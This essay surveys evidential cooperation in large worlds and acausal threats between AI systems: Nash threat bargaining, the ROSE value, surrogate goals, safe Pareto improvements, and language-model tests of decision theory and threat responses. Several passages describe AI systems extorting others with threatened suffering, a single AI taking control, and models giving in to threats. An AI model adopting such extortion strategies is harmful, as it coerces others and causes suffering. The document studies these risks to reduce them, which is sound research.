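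Agents that practise evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would have a reason to make their help conditional. Oesterheld notes that an agent whose partner cooperates unconditionally would do even better by defecting. An AI that helps others whatever they do could therefore lose out to agents that recognise this. If it responds by helping only those it expects to help in return, it becomes sensitive to the policies of particular agents, which is also necessary for it to be a target of extortion. The abilities that let it trade on better terms therefore also make threats against it more feasible, although ECL doesn't force it to give in to them.

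### How threats nobody carries out can shape a bargain

Cooperators also have to agree on terms, and threats can affect those terms even if everyone ends up cooperating. The Nash bargaining solution depends on how much each party gains over the disagreement point, so a party can improve its share by making disagreement worse for the other side.

Suppose two agents can divide 10 units between them, and each can make the other lose 10 units by giving up 1 of its own. The numbers are only illustrative. Each pair lists the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

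| If they fail to agree | Disagreement point | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither does any harm | (0, 0) | (5, 5) |
| The first harms the second | (−1, −10) | (9.5, 0.5) |
| Each harms the other | (−11, −11) | (5, 5) |

In the second row, both agents gain 10.5 compared with disagreement, but the first agent ends up with nearly everything. In this example, an agent's share grows by half the difference between the loss it threatens to impose and the loss it would suffer by carrying out the threat, so threatening a loss of 1 would achieve nothing if the agent would also lose 1.

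Suppose the second agent wants to reduce suffering and the first threatens to cause it. If the two agree, the threatened suffering doesn't occur, but she has only 0.5 units left for preventing other suffering, instead of 5. If the first agent could create suffering that she considered as bad as losing 11 units, she would be left with nothing. She may also be unable to even things out with a threat of her own, as in the third row. An agent indifferent to suffering doesn't mind if she threatens to cause it, so she would have to threaten something it does value, without causing suffering herself.

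If she insists on 5 units because she ignores threats, and the other agent insists on 9.5, the bargain fails. She then loses 10 if the other agent has committed to doing the harm.

In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), nobody announces threats or makes offers, so threats matter only if enough agents conclude that those able to do harm should get better terms.

### Choosing what to threaten

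John Nash added threats to his theory of bargaining in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his variable-threat game, each player first chooses what to do if the two reach no agreement. These choices set the disagreement point, and the players receive the Nash bargaining solution for that point. In equilibrium, neither player can get a better bargain by choosing a different threat.

Treutlein gives an example in which two players get 3 each if both simply pursue their own interests. If that is the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives them 4 each. But the second player can instead threaten an action that would reduce its own payoff to 2 and the first player's to −3. This threat raises the second player's payoff from the agreement to 4.75 and lowers the first player's to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would have received if neither had tried to cooperate. (Treutlein's figures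 of 5.5 and 2.75 are the gains over the threatened outcome.)

The most general reason to think that ECL would reduce suffering is that every participant expects to gain by their own values. Threats undermine this reason because, if a threat sets the disagreement point, suffering reducers might gain only compared with the threatened catastrophe.

Correlated decisions don't rule out such an outcome. Treutlein proves that it can be a dependency equilibrium in Spohn's sense. Each player keeps to the agreement because they believe the others would otherwise carry out their threats.

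That shows only that the beliefs are consistent, not that anyone has good reason to hold them. Treutlein doubts that threats matter much in ECL, because players in Nash's game must be able to commit to an action that would hurt them, and humans often cannot do this credibly. Treutlein also thinks that rational agents should refuse to be coerced, and so should not use a threatened outcome as the baseline for judging a deal. But if bargaining theory can guide agents who never negotiate, the part of it that deals with threats might guide them too. Treutlein leaves this question open.

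### What agents would do without a compromise

One way to keep threats out is to use a disagreement point at which everyone pursues their own values. This can fail when two of three parties gain from a separate deal, as Ann and Ben did. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues its own values. The first two can get 8 each by working together, but this cuts the third player's payoff from 15 to 5. No possible agreement gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, so at least one player always has a reason to leave the agreement.

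The first two players cooperate because it benefits them, not to threaten the third, who had only been lucky that they didn't cooperate. Treutlein therefore suggests a less generous baseline. Each player assumes that the others may form any groups they like and respond in the way worst for that player, as long as no group passes up a chance to benefit its own members. In the example, the third player's baseline falls from 15 to 5, and the other two players' baselines stay at 5.

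This baseline excludes harm that an agent would do only to improve its bargaining position, since such harm uses resources that could have benefited the agent or its partners. It still includes harm that serves an agent's other goals. If an AI's most efficient way to make paperclips involves simulations full of suffering, that suffering is part of the baseline, and a suffering reducer would have to offer the AI something to prevent it. The same applies to suffering caused by an agent that wants others to suffer.

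### The ROSE value

Treutlein also points to the ROSE value, a solution that the LessWrong user Diffractor proposed in 2022 to make bargaining more resistant to threats. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". In the simplest case, Bob chooses an action, and Alice can only pay him to choose a different one. Suppose he has these options:

| Bob's action | Bob's payoff | Alice's payoff | Total |
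|---|---|---|---|
| Do what he likes best | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Do what is best for them jointly | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Hurt Alice | 39 | −61 | −22 |

If Bob can threaten to hurt Alice, the best joint action leaves them better off by a total of 92 than if he carried out the threat. They split this gain equally, so Bob ends up with 85 and Alice with −15. If he could hurt her twice as badly, he would get more.

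Under the ROSE value, Alice gives Bob just enough to make the joint action as good for him as the action he likes best. He gets 40 and she keeps 30. How badly he could hurt her doesn't affect this split, because he would never hurt her for its own sake. When both players can act, the ROSE value averages the results of two games, one in which Alice moves first and one in which Bob does.

For the 10 units above, the ROSE solution is (5, 5) at all three disagreement points. The solution depends on the most that each agent could demand before the other would rather walk away. If neither agent can receive a negative amount, that maximum is 10 units for both, with or without the threat.

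Diffractor calls the ROSE value threat-resistant, not threat-proof. It does not reward harm that an agent could add to any of its actions, whatever the other side does. But Alice could still gain something from a conditional threat if she could move first and arrange for Bob to suffer only when he refuses her demand. Acausal threats are conditional in this way, so the ROSE value is weakest against the threats most relevant here.

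Even then, Alice can gain no more than Bob's compliance is worth to her, however much harm she threatens. If an AI can get what it wants by threatening to torture a thousand minds, it gains nothing more by threatening a billion. For suffering reducers, removing the incentive to escalate would be valuable even if some extortion remained.

Some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions, and agents who favour different ones still have to choose between them. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over that choice, which should leave less to disagree about each round, but distant agents would have to work through the rounds separately and arrive at the same answer. There is also no proof that every reasonable agent would adopt ROSE solutions, and a suffering reducer gains little by using them if the agents who could threaten her do not.

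### Whether cooperators would agree not to threaten

ECL could also make threats less common. Oesterheld argues that if thinking about correlated decisions leads us to pass up opportunities to exploit other value systems, agents who think in similar ways are more likely to do the same. Cooperators might agree never to threaten each other and to exclude anyone who does. If everyone followed such a compromise perfectly, nobody would carry out a threat, because harming one participant without benefiting another lowers the total utility they are all trying to maximize.

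The agreement is attractive to agents who don't know which side of a threat they will be on. Suppose two agents are dividing the 10 units and only one can make threats, with each equally likely to be that one. If threats always led to a deal, each agent would expect (9.5 + 0.5)/2 = 5 units, the same as without threats. They benefit from a ban only because some threats fail. If 10 percent of bargains broke down and the threatener then carried out the threat, each would expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5.5 = 3.95 units. A ban would therefore be worth about 1 unit to each agent.

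An agent that already knows it can threaten expects 0.9 × 9.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.45 units with threats and 5 without. It would prefer a ban only if more than about 43 percent of bargains broke down. To give up threats for the sake of ECL, it would have to be updateless, deciding as if it didn't know its position, or believe that its restraint is good evidence that others won't threaten it.

Such evidence may be hard to find. Chi and Aldred point out that correlation holds between particular decisions rather than between agents as a whole. Two agents could decide alike about whether to help each other when helping requires little sacrifice, and still decide differently about whether to use a threat. A powerful AI with nothing to fear faces a different choice from a vulnerable one, so the vulnerable AI can infer little from its own restraint about what the powerful one will do.

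The results of Hofstadter's donation game are not encouraging either. He hoped that most of his 20 players would cooperate, but 14 defected. One of the six cooperators flipped a coin. Another said he didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector, a motive that an agent in an unreachable region would lack. A game with 20 people in the 1980s is weak evidence about advanced AI systems, but it shows that intelligent people can draw different conclusions from the same argument.

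Excluding threateners is also difficult when nobody can observe them. ECL works by promoting values, so building a monument for distant monument lovers pleases those who make threats as much as those who don't. Cooperators could instead weight each set of values by counting only the cooperators who hold it. If half of all monument lovers were known to be extortionists, monuments would count for half as much. One extortionist among billions would hardly affect the weight of its own values, so this would deter it only if it treated its decision as evidence about what other monument lovers do. Cooperators would also need to estimate how common extortion is among agents with each set of values, which takes more knowledge than ECL usually requires.

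Without enforcement, the norm depends on the agents with the most power to threaten. They would have to reason about correlated decisions, treat their restraint as evidence that agents who could hurt them will also show restraint, and roughly agree with everyone else on what separates a threat from a hard bargain. An AI that follows CDT would have no such reason for restraint towards agents it can never meet, although it would also have no reason to threaten them.

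A suffering reducer does little to support the norm against threats by resolving never to threaten anyone with suffering. She didn't want to cause suffering anyway, so her resolution is poor evidence that agents who would have to give something up would also refrain. Refusing to use threats that might serve her own cause would be better evidence. For example, she might get more resources for preventing suffering by threatening to wreck a project that upside-focused people care about. If she declines because she wants others to show the same restraint, her decision resembles the one a potential extortionist would have to make.

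## What could be done about how AI systems handle distant counterparts

People have some influence over the AI systems they build, though they cannot enforce a norm against threats among distant civilisations. These systems may one day be able to make or receive acausal threats, or take part in ECL. The most developed proposal is to give an AI system something harmless for others to threaten.

### Surrogate goals

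In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice cares about money and even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. To protect herself, Alice adopts a new goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If she cares about this as much as her life, Bob can get her money just as well by threatening to make the sphere. If she refuses and he makes it, she has lost nothing she originally cared about.

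The same trick could work against threats to create suffering. Suppose an AI demands 5 units of resources from another AI that acts for suffering reducers, and the target gives in 60 percent of the time. When the target refuses, the threatener uses 1 unit to carry out the threat. In each pair, the first number is the threatener's payoff and the second is the payoff by the suffering reducers' original values.

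| | Threat to create suffering | Threat to make the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| **The target gives in (60%)** | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **The target refuses (40%)** | −1, −10 | −1, 0 |
| **Average** | 2.6, −7 | 2.6, −3 |

The threatener does equally well in both columns, so it has no reason to resist the change. The suffering reducers still lose resources when their AI gives in, and the threatener may use those resources badly. But if almost all targets refuse, as they might when harm takes few resources to inflict, a surrogate goal that worked would prevent almost all the suffering.

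For this to work, the target must respond to sphere threats exactly as it would have responded to threats of suffering. If it gave in to sphere threats less often, the threatener would go back to threatening suffering. Even if the target responds identically, the threatener has no reason to prefer sphere threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, mention the remedy of making the target slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But a threatener who overlooks the surrogate goal will then meet more refusals and may do more real harm.

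### What can go wrong with a surrogate goal

An AI with a surrogate goal might waste resources preventing harmless spheres. Baumann proposes choosing something that almost never occurs naturally, or having the AI object to spheres only when somebody makes them to carry out a threat. The second option requires the AI to tell threats from trades, which is difficult even for agents in contact. A threatener who wants to raise the stakes might also threaten to cause the suffering as well as make the sphere. Baumann therefore suggests making the AI mind larger spheres more, so that the threatener can raise the stakes with a bigger sphere instead.

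The threatener also has to believe that the goal is real. Once Alice has adopted it, she has a reason to keep it secret, because anyone who learns of it can use it against her. She can more easily announce the goal before adopting it, and an AI could have such a goal from the start. If Bob thinks the goal is a ruse, he will threaten her life as before, and she is no worse off than without it.

Another difficulty is that the surrogate goal should leave threats as profitable as they were before. If threats become less profitable, threateners may punish agents for adopting such goals by targeting what those agents originally cared about. If threats become more profitable, there will be more extortion.

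In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann considers private information one of the two main obstacles. A target may not know how much a particular threatener stands to lose from each kind of threat, for example because it cannot tell how third parties would react. Baumann (2019) models this problem mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information*.

Suppose, for example, that half of all threateners would use 1 unit to create suffering and 2 units to make the sphere, while the other half would use 2 units to create suffering and 1 to make the sphere. If the target gives in to both threats 60 percent of the time, the first half will keep threatening suffering. To get them to switch to the sphere, the target would have to give in to sphere threats about 66 percent of the time. That would raise the other half's average profit to about 2.9 units, from 2.2 before there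 was any surrogate goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came up with a similar idea independently, objects that the modified agent would want to modify itself again. Alice now cares about platinum spheres, so she has a reason to protect that goal with a second surrogate goal, or to stop caring about spheres. Baumann thinks she could stabilize her new goals by also caring about keeping them. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of treating threats to the spheres as seriously as threats to what it values.

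### Surrogate goals without contact

An agent in an unreachable region cannot announce its surrogate goal. A threatener that could simulate the agent in detail might discover the goal, and such a threatener would also be best able to make acausal threats. But a cruder threatener, which only assumes that many agents hate suffering and would make concessions to prevent it, could not guess that one of them has a surrogate goal of preventing spheres 42.82 centimetres across.

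Even a threatener that knew about the sphere might prefer to threaten suffering, because that threat affects every suffering reducer in the universe. Baumann describes a small version of this problem, in which Alice's relatives also want her to live. If each family member adopts a different surrogate goal, Bob can still pressure the whole family by threatening Alice's life, while threatening to make her sphere would pressure only Alice.

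Distant suffering reducers would have to adopt the same surrogate goal without discussing it. Baumann suggests that they may need a Schelling point, an obvious choice like meeting at the Eiffel Tower at noon. It is hard to think of a goal that would be obvious to every civilisation and also harmless, rare and unrelated to anything they already value. Some agents might also deliberately pick an unusual goal so that fewer threats affect them. Surrogate goals therefore look much more useful for AI systems that are in contact with each other.

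### A test in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. The surrogate goal was to prevent money from being burned.

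The simplest method was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt and ask the model to adopt it. Another was to fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples. The researchers also tried a method with three prompts. In the first, the model decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model translates it into an ordinary threat in the second. In the third, the model responds to the translation without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals, because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less willing to give in. A fourth method added training for the translation step.

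Fine-tuning reproduced the models' usual responses best, the three-prompt method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-prompt method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The researchers favour the three-prompt method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

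These results show that the required behaviour is feasible in simple cases. The models were old, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and could only give in or refuse. Without special instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The experiment also had no threatener that could choose its target, so it did not test whether a surrogate goal would divert threats.

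### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents play a game that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever the original outcome would have been. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named them in 2017. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer developed the more general idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022).

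Suppose each player in a game delegates to a representative, such as an AI system, and trusts it to play well. The players can agree to change their representatives' instructions, which may mean ruling out some actions or changing how the representatives value outcomes. For example, the representatives might get into a fight that would leave each player 10 points worse off. The players could agree to replace the fight with a harmless ceremony and tell the representatives to treat the ceremony as equally bad. If the representatives then play as they would have played the original game, a ceremony takes place whenever there would have been a fight, and nothing else changes. The players can agree to this without knowing how likely a fight was.

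Oesterheld and Conitzer relate safe Pareto improvements to a correspondence between the outcomes of the original game and those of the new one. They also prove that finding such an improvement is NP-complete under particular assumptions about how representatives play, so no known method is fast for all large games. The guarantee holds only if the representatives treat the two games alike. The language model experiment tested a simple version of this condition.

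*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers players who have beliefs about what the others will do. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other programs before it acts. A program can include a renegotiation step, in which it works out what would happen by default and, if the other programs will do the same, switches to an outcome that is better for everyone. Under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers to include such a step.

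Under similar conditions, players who choose what looks best to them are guaranteed at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. If two agents are dividing 10 units and neither can receive a negative share, this minimum is 0. That may be a poor deal for suffering reducers, but it is much better than the −10 they might get if the bargain failed and the other side carried out a threat.

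Neither result applies directly to agents that never communicate. Oesterheld and Conitzer's players must coordinate their instructions. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's players don't have to agree on a particular improvement beforehand, but their programs must be able to read each other. Distant AI systems could at best predict each other's programs. If one wrongly predicted that the other would not renegotiate, the original conflict would go ahead.

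Making conflict less harmful could also make agents more willing to risk it. A player who knows that a fight will be only symbolic might demand more than before. The program result includes conditions on beliefs partly to exclude this response, and it isn't clear that real agents would satisfy them.

### The case for delay

Finnveden would leave most questions about ECL to future people, who will know more about what other civilisations want. He is more concerned about irreversible mistakes that people or early AI systems might make before then. They might make unwise commitments because they think they are in a commitment race, or learn too much too early.

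Under EDT, learning what a distant civilisation does removes an agent's reason to cooperate with it, much as the postal clerk's news did in the donation game. Finnveden writes that nobody has yet formalized a decision theory under which information can't harm the agent.

Chi Nguyen's *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* illustrates another way information can prevent cooperation. Alice and Bob might each lose all their money, and they can agree to share whatever is left. Suppose they have $10,000 each and know that exactly one of them will lose it, with equal chances. Sharing guarantees each of them $5,000, so anyone who prefers that to a coin toss between $10,000 and nothing should accept.

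Now suppose Alice finds out in advance who will lose. If Bob will lose, she refuses to share. If she will lose, she agrees to share, and Bob pays her $5,000. If Bob knows that she has looked, he should turn down any deal she is willing to make. Alice is then worse off than if she had been unable to look, because she has lost her insurance.

People can often get away with looking in secret. Nguyen thinks this would be very difficult in acausal cooperation, but doesn't give the details. One possible reason is that the other party relies on predicting what kind of agent it is dealing with, and an agent that looks when it can is a different kind from one that doesn't.

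Like this insurance, a ban on threats appeals most to agents that don't yet know whether they will be able to make threats. An AI that investigated its position too early could lose the chance to join such an agreement, unless it was updateless.

Finnveden raises the possibility of keeping early AI systems away from questions about distant counterparts until both they and humans can handle them better. This could reduce suffering by preventing rash commitments to make threats or to refuse to give in to them. It would be hard to enforce because language models learn from text that already contains much of the discussion, and a developer that held back could not make its competitors do the same. It seems more practical to stop AI systems from making binding commitments or studying particular distant agents in detail than to keep them ignorant of decision theory.

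Delay could also backfire. An AI that has never considered acausal threats may react badly to its first one. Nguyen suggests exposing AI systems to acausal interactions and other difficult philosophical topics during training, so that people can see how they react before the stakes are high, but acknowledges that this might make the systems harder to control. An AI might also do something early on that makes its decisions less correlated with those of distant agents, and it would have to know about ECL beforehand to avoid this.

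Nguyen proposes teaching AI systems to recognise when it might be better not to learn something. Such a system could consider whether to commit to sharing before it checks who will lose money. But to judge whether a fact is dangerous, the system needs some idea of what the fact might be, and working that out may already give it too much information.

### Preferences that are easy to satisfy

An AI might also cause less suffering if its preferences were easier to satisfy, or "less fussy" in Nguyen's term, because other agents could more easily reach agreements with it. This matters most if humans lose control of AI, because an AI under human control would presumably act on human preferences instead of its own.

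One way to make an AI less fussy is to have it value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Suppose an AI can either accept 40 percent of some resources or start a conflict that gives it an even chance of getting everything or nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it prefers the conflict, which gives it 50 percent on average. If it values them by the square root of their amount, the deal is worth about 0.63 and the conflict only 0.5, so it accepts the deal. Nguyen expects little opposition to training AI systems to avoid risk, since most people would like that anyway, but doesn't claim to know how to make such training work reliably.

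Having something to lose may also discourage an AI from fighting, but it gives threateners something to threaten. Distant agents can do little to hurt an AI that cares only about its immediate surroundings, but they also have almost nothing to offer it, so it would be a poor target for acausal threats and a poor partner in ECL.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a related idea, value porosity, in 2014. As Nguyen describes it, an AI with porous values cares about what happens everywhere and wants things that others can provide very easily. For example, it might highly value a particular small pattern, wherever it exists. A distant civilisation that opposes suffering could produce the pattern with almost no effort, giving the AI a reason to avoid causing suffering in its own region.

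The danger is that anyone could influence the AI this easily, including agents who want others to suffer. Porous values would reduce suffering only if agents who oppose suffering could offer the AI more of what it wants than agents who favour it. The AI would also have to predict which distant agents were offering something and what they wanted in return, as in any acausal trade.

### What language models say about decision theory

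Whether an AI takes part in ECL or gives in to acausal threats depends partly on its decision theory, so researchers have begun to test language models on the subject. The main benchmark, DTBench, comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and is the current version of a dataset that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. Epoch AI describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Of these, 407 have correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and the other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box or two. Random guessing scores about 40 percent on the first group. A second expert checked every answer, and the benchmark's creators think the highest achievable score is close to 100 percent.

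More capable models tend to prefer EDT's answers to CDT's. Across models from all developers, this preference has a correlation of about 0.8 with scores on the first group of questions. The correlation is 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's. Nobody knows the cause. Better reasoning might lead models towards EDT, but newer models may also have learned from more text by people who reject CDT.

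DTBench reveals little about how a model would respond to extortion, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of its questions, whereas ordinary EDT and FDT give different answers about mechanical blackmail. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol directly which theory they preferred, both chose FDT in all 100 attempts. But small changes in wording can reverse a model's answer. In another test, a Claude Fable model took both boxes in Newcomb's problem when asked in the usual way, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

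### From answers to conduct

A model that gives EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem may not follow EDT when it bargains on someone's behalf. The problem specifies how accurate the predictor is and what the boxes can contain, and the model's training data includes many discussions of similar puzzles. In a negotiation, the model would first have to notice that the other party's decision was correlated with its own.

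Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, studied models' choices instead of their opinions. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and recorded ten decisions per model at each level. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent similarity and reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten decisions at 80 percent similarity but in none at 100 percent.

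The models' written reasoning suggests that many of them cooperated out of self-interest. Most often, their reasoning assumed that a player who did not make the same choice as them would defect. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy described at the start, cooperating is better under EDT if the other player makes the same choice as you more than 75 percent of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. If the other player instead defects whenever it does not follow your choice, the threshold drops to 50 percent.

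Several models did not check whether the similarity score was informative. The researchers told them that some scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which have no bearing on how another player will decide. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally ignored those scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. Models also judged themselves much more similar to other models than a comparison of their answers indicated, especially on a set of very difficult academic questions.

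This is worrying for ECL, which depends on judging correlations that nobody can check. An AI that overestimates its similarity to distant agents might make large sacrifices and get nothing in return. If it acts for suffering reducers, it might stop preventing suffering nearby because it wrongly expects others to prevent more elsewhere. The models also cooperated less in a game with more than two players, and ECL involves an enormous number of them. But all these games were short and had invented payoffs, so they are weak evidence about what a more advanced system would do with real resources.

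Training can also change a model's decision theory unintentionally. In one experiment, researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy gained 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1. The training scored each of 16 attempts against the other 15 and reinforced those that scored above average. If half of them cooperated, a cooperating attempt averaged about 0 points and a defecting one about 1. The training therefore reinforced defection, although every copy would have scored higher if all of them cooperated than if all of them defected.

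Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the 130 DTBench questions about its own views, 24 answers switched from favouring EDT to favouring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. The researchers designed the training to make this effect easy to produce, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. But a developer may influence which decision theory its models favour without ever thinking about decision theory.

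### Whether to teach AI systems a decision theory

AI systems could be trained to follow a decision theory that recommends ECL. Wei Dai objects that decision theory has too many open problems for this. He doubts that researchers will solve them in time to trust an AI with a theory that humans chose, at least for decisions as important as whether and how to practise ECL. He would rather make AI systems philosophically competent and let them work out decision theory before they make such decisions.

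The objection is strong. EDT pays in XOR blackmail, FDT relies on suppositions that nobody knows how to formalize, and CDT gives an agent no reason to cooperate with anyone it can't affect. An AI trained to follow any of these theories rigidly could repeat that theory's mistakes on a vast scale. Giving in to threats would encourage other agents to threaten suffering, and refusing at the wrong time would cause them to carry out those threats.

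Nguyen also prefers improving AI systems' competence to pushing them towards particular views, but worries that their conclusions may depend on arbitrary features of their training. The experiment with Kimi shows that this can happen. Developers who leave decision theory to the AI will therefore still have influenced its views. They could at least look for training methods that push models towards a particular theory and try to correct for their effect.

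It is also hard to tell whether an AI is philosophically competent. DTBench can measure how well a model understands what each decision theory implies, but there is no answer key for which theory is right. Nguyen suggests training AI systems to recognise when they have little evidence and must rely on intuition, and to defer to humans in those cases. That would help only if the humans had time to think, and an AI might face an irreversible decision before anyone was ready. Even a philosophically competent AI could be indifferent to suffering, and its competence might then make it better at extortion. Nguyen is unsure whether making AI systems wiser would be good or bad if humans lost control of them.

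A less ambitious approach is to settle how an AI should behave in a few specific situations without choosing a decision theory for it. People may be more confident that an AI should not threaten to torture simulated minds than that it should follow FDT. Surrogate goals also fit this approach. They require only that the AI respond to a harmless threat as it would to a harmful one, and they leave open whether it should give in.

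## How much weight these ideas should get in suffering-focused priorities

Suffering-focused people have few researchers and little money, so they have to choose which projects to pursue. A researcher who studies how AI systems might deal with agents they can never meet could instead work on preventing conflict between AI systems that interact directly.

In a LessWrong discussion, one writer calls bad acausal dynamics the most important s-risk. An AI elsewhere in the multiverse might blackmail an AI on Earth into torturing everyone, or Earth's AI might fail to make the trades that would have prevented the blackmail. Another writer has thought a lot about ECL and considers it extremely important, but can hardly think of a way it would affect anyone's views on s-risks. They prefer to work on causal conflict, which has happened countless times in history and is speculative only when applied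 to AI. That history is a good reason to start with causal conflict, but the application to AI is a large exception. Someone also asks whether the first writer realises how lunatic the blackmail scenario sounds, but sounding lunatic does not show that it is unlikely.

### How ordinary conflict compares

Oesterheld works on ordinary conflict between AI systems as well as on ECL. In a 2023 AXRP podcast interview, he gave the example of governments that use AI systems to help make decisions, and said that conflicts between such governments could be very serious.

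*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how a conflict between AI systems could start with a commitment race. Two systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of the same resource before either can verify what the other has done. Unlike distant agents, these systems know of each other and compete for the same resource.

Ordinary conflict looks more likely overall than acausal threats, because an acausal threat has to meet many more conditions. But if a single AI system ends up controlling everything within reach, it will have nobody to fight unless it meets aliens, and it could still reason about distant agents. People who expect one system to take over should therefore give acausal threats relatively more weight.

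The case for acausal ideas usually relies on scale. In an appeal for 2023 funding, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wrote that the non-causal implications of people's actions could dwarf their causal influence, if people should consider such implications at all. However, a large universe also raises the stakes of work on ordinary conflict. Suppose a suffering reducer who follows EDT decides to work on preventing wars between AI systems. Her decision is evidence that people like her elsewhere do the same, each protecting their own region. If there are a thousand of them, her decision has about a thousand times as much at stake. This argument relies only on correlations with people who share her values, which are probably the strongest, while ECL relies on correlations with people who don't.

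Causal conflict is easier to study than acausal conflict, because researchers can watch existing AI systems negotiate and test whether a change in training helps, but they can't test how a distant civilisation responds. The LessWrong writer who prioritises work on causal conflict adds that good solutions would hardly need promoting, since every AI system would adopt them out of self-interest, whatever its goals. DiGiovanni agrees that AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early systems or their developers might rule them out by mistake. An extra researcher can achieve less if AI systems are likely to adopt good solutions anyway.

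Both fields are small, and acausal research is the more neglected. Chi Nguyen and her colleagues wrote that they knew of nobody else working on their problem even close to full-time in *Acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*, their 2025 appeal on Manifund, a website for charitable projects. Neglect makes the first few researchers more valuable if they can make progress, but a problem can also be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

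### A worked comparison

A rough calculation can show which of these judgements matter most. Every number in it is an assumption for illustration. Let *P* be the probability that a danger or an opportunity is real, and *S* the amount of suffering at stake if it is. Let *t* be the share of that suffering that doubling the number of researchers would affect, so that one more researcher among *n* affects about *t*/*n* of it. Let *h* be the chance that the work helps, and suppose that it otherwise does equal harm. One more researcher can then expect to prevent

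*P* · *S* · (*t*/*n*) · (2*h* − 1)

units of suffering.

| Assumption | Ordinary conflict | Acausal threats | ECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, *P* | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Suffering at stake, *S* | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that doubling the work affects, *t* | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Researchers now, *n* | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that the work helps, *h* | 70% | 55% | 55% |
| **Result for one more researcher** | **0.04** | **0.002** | **0.02** |

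On these assumptions, an extra researcher working on ordinary conflict prevents twice as much suffering as one working on ECL and 20 times as much as one working on acausal threats. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Ordinary conflict | Acausal threats | ECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal threats and ECL are 10 times as likely to matter | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Their stakes are 1,000 times larger | 0.04 | 2 | 20 |
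| All stakes are 1,000 times larger | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Doubling the work on ordinary conflict affects only 1% of the suffering | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Each field has 50 researchers | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Work on acausal threats and ECL helps 45% of the time | 0.04 | −0.002 | −0.02 |

Nobody could defend these numbers to within a factor of 10, so the twofold lead over ECL means very little. The lead over acausal threats is larger, but it disappears if the stakes of those threats are more than 20 times higher than assumed.

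The amount of suffering at stake has no obvious upper limit in a large universe, so anyone who multiplies only the acausal stakes by the size of the universe will rank acausal work first, almost regardless of the other numbers. As the third row shows, this would be a mistake for someone who follows EDT, because the same multiplication applies to ordinary conflict.

The other factor is the chance that the work helps rather than harms. If that chance falls from 55 to 50 percent, acausal work has no expected value, and below 50 percent it does harm in expectation. For work on ordinary conflict, a drop from 70 to 60 percent would only halve the expected value.

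It therefore seems reasonable for most suffering-focused researchers to work on ordinary conflict and for a few people who are good at decision theory to study acausal interactions. Much of the value of the acausal work in this example comes from how few people do it, so its value would shrink as more joined.

### What suffering-focused organisations have done

Organisations that work on s-risks have mostly made the same choice. The Center for Reducing Suffering publishes Tobias Baumann's typology of incidental, agential and natural s-risks. It has no separate category for acausal threats, which would count as agential s-risks, along with wars and ordinary extortion.

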